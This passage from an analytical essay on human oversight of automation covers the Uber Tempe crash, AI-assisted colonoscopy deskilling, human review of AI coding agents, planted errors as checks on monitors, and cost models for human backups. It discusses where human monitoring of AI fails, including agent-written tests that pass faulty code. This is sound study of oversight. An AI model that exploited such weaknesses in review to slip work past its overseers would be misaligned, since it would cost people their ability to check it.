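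Most of these experiments had student participants, and only three used experts. Participants also worked with the automation only briefly, so the results provide little evidence about skills that fade over months or years.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving Volvo SUV killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported that the road was dry and had street lighting. An operator sat in the driver's seat because Uber relied on an attentive person to take over if the software failed.

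The software handled people who crossed away from a crosswalk particularly poorly. According to the findings reported by KPBS (2019), it failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian who was jaywalking, and Uber had not designed the system's braking to prevent a crash that was only moments away. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes the investigators as saying the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path.

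The software kept changing the label it gave the woman. According to *Blind Spot*, it restarted its tracking with every change, so it didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. Smart Cities Dive reported that it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow gradually. About a second later it alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel.

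At 40 miles an hour, the car covered about 18 metres a second. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs about 50 metres to stop. At that speed, the first detection came about 100 metres before the impact, and the alert came less than four metres before it. An operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to stop or swerve, but the alert came too late for either.

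Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone instead of at the road, and Fortune (2019) reported that she had been watching a video. The NTSB found that she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour in Bainbridge's account of attention, so the phone explains her inattention better than the length of the drive does.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It also lists contributing factors at Uber, including poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency.

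Uber had given its safety driver a steering wheel and pedals but little to help her stay attentive or anticipate a failure. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking and driver-alertness detection were both off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two safety drivers in each test car to one, while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise used two. According to Fortune, the Uber unit also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

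A second person might have noticed Herzberg, or at least the phone, but two people can each assume that the other is watching. An earlier alert would have been more useful. The changing labels could have triggered one, because they showed that the software couldn't identify something ahead. But a test car meets many objects it can't identify, and an operator who hears constant alarms may start to ignore them.

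One crash can't show how often safety drivers fail, since nobody investigates the occasions when they brake in time. People are also unreliable when they do the driving themselves. Road crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018, and in testimony to the US Senate the NTSB linked the large majority of those crashes to human error. The case against Uber's design is that it treated an unaided person as a dependable backup, as Boeing had with the 737 MAX, and made that person the only protection against an error the software couldn't recognise.

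### Does skill fade when AI helps?

A doctor who uses an AI system to find growths in the bowel may one day have to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

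Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients, and afterwards in 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, doctors missed them in about six more patients out of every hundred.

This fits Bainbridge's argument better than the laboratory experiments do, because experienced doctors were doing their normal work over several months. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Other things at the centres may also have changed. The result also doesn't distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of effort, since doctors used to AI help might look less carefully without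 having lost any skill. The remedies differ, since practice restores skill, while a reminder that the AI is off might be enough to restore effort.

### Reviewing code that an AI agent wrote

A programmer who reviews an AI agent's code is in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator. But faulty code does no harm until somebody runs it, so she can spend half an hour on a problem, whereas the Tempe operator had only seconds. Her main constraint is attention, because an agent can write code faster than a person can understand it.

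Suppose an agent produces 3,000 changes over 100 working days, and 60 of them contain a serious fault. A programmer with four hours a day for reviewing can spend eight minutes on each of the day's 30 changes or half an hour on eight of them. If she finds 40 per cent of faults in a short review and 80 per cent in a long one, the results are as follows.

| How she spends the time | Faults that get through |
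|---|---|
| Eight minutes on every change | 36 |
| Half an hour on eight changes a day, chosen at random | 47 |
| Half an hour on the eight riskiest, if these contain 80 per cent of the faults | 22 |

Careful reviews are worthwhile only if the reviewer has some way to know where to look, such as a rule that code handling passwords or payments always gets more time.

Approving a change is also easy to do without thinking, much like copying down a gauge reading. Automated tests can act as an alarm that doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. But if the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, faulty code can pass because the tests reflect the same misunderstanding. Someone who knows what the program is for would have to write some of the tests, or at least read them first.

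Bainbridge advised that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. For a coding agent, that would mean making small changes and giving a reason for each. This would slow the agent somewhat, but the reviewer would understand what she is approving.

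Over the longer term, reviewers may become less skilled. Many of today's reviewers learned to recognise bad code by writing and repairing it, and people who start their careers as reviewers may not get that practice. The Polish study is a reason to take this seriously, but finding a growth on a screen and understanding a program are different skills, and one may fade faster than the other.

### Is passive monitoring the problem?

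Supporters of Coactive Design can reply that most of these people were monitors, not partners. The Tempe operator could direct the car, but she had little way to observe that the software was uncertain or to predict that it would not brake. Designers doing an interdependence analysis would have asked what she needed in order to do both.

The reply has some force, and Bainbridge anticipated part of it. She reported the criticism that function allocation does nothing to maintain operators' skills and motivation, and she ended by discussing ways for people and computers to collaborate. But the reply becomes circular if we call an arrangement a partnership only when it works, because then no failure can count against partnership. Designers need to show in advance that a particular kind of involvement makes people better at catching errors.

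The best evidence for active involvement is the pattern in the 18 experiments, where people took over better from less automated systems. This suggests keeping operators involved in choosing actions if poor takeovers are a serious concern. However, routine performance was worse with less automation, and the experiments did not reveal a level of automation that avoids this trade-off.

Some kinds of involvement can also make performance worse. In one study Bainbridge described, operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation apparently helps most when people are busy, which is also when they are most likely to stop checking it.

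#### Taking turns

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. A second experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives some evidence of what happens when people and automation take turns. Eighteen young adults did the flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, worked with one task automated for ten, and then did everything by hand again. They repeated this four times. Six others did all the tasks by hand throughout.

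Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice and was not significant for fuel management. Their performance did not get significantly worse when they returned to full manual control. This suggests short periods of automation do little harm, but ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade. The participants supervised the automation only moderately well, reporting between a quarter and a half of its small deviations.

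#### Training for failures

Simulators let operators practise events that rarely happen. Bainbridge recommended them but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

It is unclear how much training improves people as a backup. None of the 18 experiments let participants experience the automation's failures during training, although earlier research had found that doing so affects how people use automation. Such experience may help, since people in the gauge experiment who were used to constant reliability improved somewhat, though only after the automation had shut down completely.

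#### Changing the workload

Having fewer competing tasks clearly helped people in the gauge experiments, where those who only watched the gauges caught failures very efficiently. But companies often automate a task so that the operator can do something else. If she has to watch the machine full time, the company may save nothing. And if the machine rarely fails, she would again be watching a screen on which little happens, with the same problems as before.

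Another approach is to have the machine adjust to the operator. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes estimating a person's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data so that a system can detect when its operator is struggling and adapt its help. The machine then supports the person who backs it up. But the operator also has to keep track of the division of work, which can now change without her asking. According to one study that Bainbridge cites, people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or responsibility becomes as unclear as in a badly organised human team.

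#### Planting errors

People watched the automation more closely when its reliability varied, but deliberately making it worse would be a poor remedy because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting it. A manager could instead plant errors that don't come from the machine. In the warehouse, he might tell the worker that he will mislabel parcels from time to time, then put wrong labels on 20 over a month and remove any she misses before they leave the building.

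The manager would also learn how good a backup she is. If she caught 15 of the 20, his best estimate of her catch rate would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 51 to 91. That estimate is rough, but it comes from her normal work, with its normal distractions. Uber could have run a similar check by regularly reviewing video from inside its cars to see whether its operators were watching the road.

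Some failures happen too fast for any of these remedies. Bainbridge argued that a process that can go wrong within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

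## When is a task better left to one performer?

A task may be better left to one performer if failures are over before a partner can respond, or if the partner would spoil more work than it corrects. This holds even though the task then has a single point of failure.

### When help can't arrive in time

Suppose an operator tries to keep a two-legged robot balanced over a link with a delay of 500 milliseconds. The robot's centre of mass is one metre up. A push has moved its capture point, where it would have to step to stop, two centimetres ahead of the spot where its foot presses on the ground. If nothing corrects this, the gap grows exponentially:

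gap after t seconds = starting gap × e^(t × √(g/h))

After half a second, the gap is almost ten centimetres. If the foot extends 13 centimetres forward, the capture point passes the front of the foot after 0.6 seconds, and the robot must take a step or fall. The link delay takes up half a second, leaving the operator a tenth of a second to notice the problem and choose a correction. People need about twice as long just to react to a signal they are expecting. Software on the robot can adjust its balance hundreds of times a second, so designers have to leave balancing to the software.

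Distance has the same effect in space. When NASA landed the rover Curiosity on Mars in August 2012, the descent took about seven minutes, and a radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth. By the time engineers heard that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for about seven minutes.

A Mars rover gets plenty of help once it has landed. Signals take as long to arrive as they did during the descent, but the rover can now wait for them. In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues mentioned the rover as a machine that NASA's engineers tightly controlled. Engineers can help even Voyager 1, where a signal takes nearly a day each way, if the problem can wait. In November 2023 it began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to a memory chip, moved the affected code elsewhere, and had readable data again by April 2024. Designers therefore have to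 ask separately for each subtask whether help can arrive in time.

If no help can arrive in time, coverage is zero, and a step succeeds only as often as the performer does. A better screen for the operator would be a waste of money, which should go on sensors, testing and perhaps an on-board backup that works differently, like the simple controller in a Simplex design. People can still contribute beforehand, for example by choosing a safe landing site. A programme can also survive the loss of one machine if it has another. NASA launched two Voyagers in 1977 and two Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in 2003. However, machines of the same design may fail for the same reason.

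### A partner brings new dependencies

Support has drawbacks even when it can arrive in time. The 2014 article on Coactive Design illustrates this with a guide dog. The dog can help its blind owner avoid obstacles, but the owner has to understand the dog's movements and give it commands it can follow. The dog also needs training, food and rest. If it falls ill and the owner has stopped practising with a cane, he may no longer manage a walk he used to do alone.

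In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) accepted that joint activity is inherently more constraining than independent activity, even when the task looks the same. Two musicians playing a duet have to adjust to each other, unlike a soloist playing the same piece. Partners also take on obligations that apply even when nobody has assigned them a task. They may have to help in certain situations, for example, or avoid using more than their share of a limited resource.

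Engineers usually advise dividing a system so that its subsystems interact as little as possible. If each of ten subsystems can interact with every other, there are 45 connections to check, and a change to one subsystem may cause trouble in any of the other nine. If each passes its result only to the next, there are nine connections. Coactive Design gives nearly the opposite advice, to look for useful interactions and exploit them. *Interdependence design principles in practice*, which supports this approach, acknowledges that people have historically avoided interdependence because it is complex. It adds that interactions in complex, tightly coupled systems can be hard to predict, with possibly catastrophic results where the risks are high.

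Designers can follow both pieces of advice to some extent by keeping each connection narrow. If the warehouse worker can type any destination into the robot's navigation software, a typo can send it anywhere in the building. If she has only a stop button, the worst she can do is stop it at a bad moment. The button gives her fewer ways to help, but it also leaves the designer fewer possible failures to test. Any connection that lets her correct the robot also lets her mislead it, so a designer should have a specific benefit in mind before adding one.

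A weak performer can also take up more of its partner's time than it saves. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues noted in 2010 that a machine without a minimum of autonomy is a burden on its team. Suppose a worker can read a label in ten seconds, and a robot reading labels for her asks for help with about 40 per cent of them. If each request takes her half a minute because she has to walk over to the robot, she spends an average of 12 seconds per label. She would be faster without the robot, so the task is better left to her.

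### When does a partner do more harm than good?

Suppose a partner corrects 72 per cent of failures, as the worker did in the earlier calculations, but also spoils 2 per cent of the steps the performer got right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she helps a performer that fails 5 per cent of the time and hurts one that fails 1 per cent.

| Performer's failure rate | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled steps | Success alone | Success with partner |
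|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points | 1.9 points | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| 1% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 99.0% | 97.7% |

The share of the supporting partner's interventions that are right falls from about two-thirds with the less reliable performer to just over a quarter with the more reliable one, although her skill hasn't changed.

Let q be the performer's failure rate, c the coverage, and s the share of correct steps that the partner spoils. Gain and loss are equal when q × c = (1 − q) × s, so

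break-even failure rate = s / (c + s)

Here it is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 2.7 per cent. A partner is worth having for a performer that fails more often than this, and does harm if the performer fails less often. The calculation leaves out the cost of coordination, and it treats a mistaken intervention as being as bad as a failure. Without those simplifications, a partner pays when

q × c × cost of a failure > (1 − q) × s × cost of a mistaken intervention + cost of coordination

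In the warehouse, a misread label costs £20 to put right. A mistaken intervention might cost the same if it sends the parcel to the wrong address, or only £2 if it makes the robot read the label again.

| Cost of a mistaken intervention | Cost of coordination per label | Partner pays above a failure rate of |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | None | 2.7% |
| £20 | 10p | 3.4% |
| £2 | None | 0.3% |
| £2 | 10p | 1.0% |

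The harm done by the partner's mistakes matters most in this example. A designer who makes those mistakes easy to undo can justify adding a partner even when the robot is very reliable.

The calculation also assumes that the partner is equally good with both performers. In practice, a better robot's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. If the partner corrected only 36 per cent of failures instead of 72, the break-even failure rate would rise from 2.7 to 5.3 per cent. But if she corrected only 36 per cent because she stepped in only when sure, and spoiled just one correct step in 500, she would help any performer that fails more than about 0.6 per cent of the time. A manager who replaces a robot with a more reliable one should therefore reconsider when the partner may overrule the new one.

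The manager may also have to choose between a partner and a better robot. In the first table, the robot that fails 1 per cent of the time does better alone than the other robot does with help. If both cost the same and all failures are about equally bad, he should buy the better robot and let it read labels alone.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. The researchers then asked whether the combination did better than people alone, and whether it did better than whichever of the two did better alone.

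The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that must keep a person in charge, perhaps for legal reasons, would therefore gain on average from adding the AI. If it were free to choose, it would have done better on average by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better. Malone, who directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, told MIT Sloan that the second result was the team's most surprising finding.

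The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which had the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy. The last column gives the best possible result, calculated by assuming that people and the AI err independently and that the person sides with the right one whenever only one of them is right.

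| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

With the birds, people captured most of the possible gain. With the reviews, they overturned more of the AI's correct judgements than its wrong ones, a net loss of four correct judgements in every 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, a partner tends to be least able to correct a performer that is better than she is at the task.

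Judging a pair against the better of its two members is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which member is better. A manager who tossed a coin to decide whether a person or the AI should check the hotel reviews could have expected 64 per cent accuracy, less than the 69 per cent they achieved together. Once the manager has tested each of them alone, he can choose the better one, and this argument for working together no longer applies.

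The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, the combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks alone was not, since only 34 of the 370 results came from them. The researchers' explanation is that creative work often needs both a person's ideas and a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do as well or better.

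#### What it means for Coactive Design

Some of the findings fit poorly with Coactive Design. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice should make the AI easier to observe and predict, but neither made a significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that results might improve if the AI did only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. That is close to function allocation, which the designers of Coactive Design rejected. Only three of the experiments divided the work this way in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

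Supporters of Coactive Design can reply that few of these experiments tested the kind of partnership they recommend. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. An explanation may help that person understand the advice, but it doesn't let them correct a mistake halfway through, as IHMC's operator could with his script. The analysis also left out every task that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, because it needed a score for each. It therefore doesn't cover required interdependence, where a partner is most obviously worth having.

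The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The researchers estimate that almost 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The type of AI and the year of publication both made a significant difference. The experiments also may not resemble the way people use AI at work. The pattern suggests that adding a person to check an AI system's decisions will do harm more often as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But newer systems are also used much more for creative work, where the results for partnerships were more encouraging.

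### A backup as insurance

Average accuracy weights every mistake equally, so it can fail to reflect the value of a backup that prevents rare disasters. Johnson and Bradshaw compare teamwork with insurance. A policyholder will probably pay more in premiums over the next few years than he gets back, but the policy may save him from ruin. Similarly, a good co-pilot who checks the flight path makes no measurable difference on a flight where nothing goes wrong.

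Suppose the warehouse also stores medicine. The robot misreads 1 per cent of labels. Most of these errors cost £20, but one in a hundred sends somebody the wrong medicine and costs £20,000. The worker corrects 72 per cent of the errors but spoils 2 per cent of the correct readings, at a cost of £20 each. The average results for 10,000 labels are as follows.

| | Robot alone | Robot and worker |
|---|---|---|
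| Wrong labels | 100 | 226 |
| Cost of the robot's errors | £21,980 | £6,154 |
| Cost of the worker's mistakes | None | £3,960 |
| Worker's time, at 10p a label | None | £1,000 |
| Total cost | £21,980 | £11,114 |

The worker more than doubles the number of wrong labels but halves the total cost. A manager who compared only accuracy would take her off the job.

An ordinary experiment would probably miss her value. The dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 labels, so a test with 500 labels has a 95 per cent chance of containing none. Vaccaro and colleagues report that some of the studies they combined measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15. Even if a test did include a dangerous error, an accuracy score would count it as one mistake among many.

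But the comparison with insurance doesn't justify every partner who shows no benefit. When nothing goes wrong on a flight, an inattentive co-pilot looks as useful as an attentive one. In the warehouse, the premium is the £4,960 cost of the worker's time and mistakes. If she catches 72 per cent of the ordinary errors but never the dangerous one, she saves only £1,426 and the warehouse is still exposed to the disaster. The manager can check whether she would catch the dangerous error by including some medicine labels among the errors he plants.

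The argument also depends on her mistakes being milder than the robot's. If one in a hundred of her mistakes also sent somebody the wrong medicine, she would cause about two such errors in every 10,000 labels. The robot alone causes one, so she would increase the risk she was there to reduce.

The manager can lower the premium by asking the worker to check only the parcels where an error could be dangerous. Suppose the medicine has its own shelves and accounts for 500 of the 10,000 labels, and the robot misreads these at the same rate as the rest. If the worker checks only those 500 and the robot reads the other 9,500 alone, her time costs £50 and her mistakes about £200. She still prevents 72 per cent of the dangerous errors, and the total cost falls to about £7,800.
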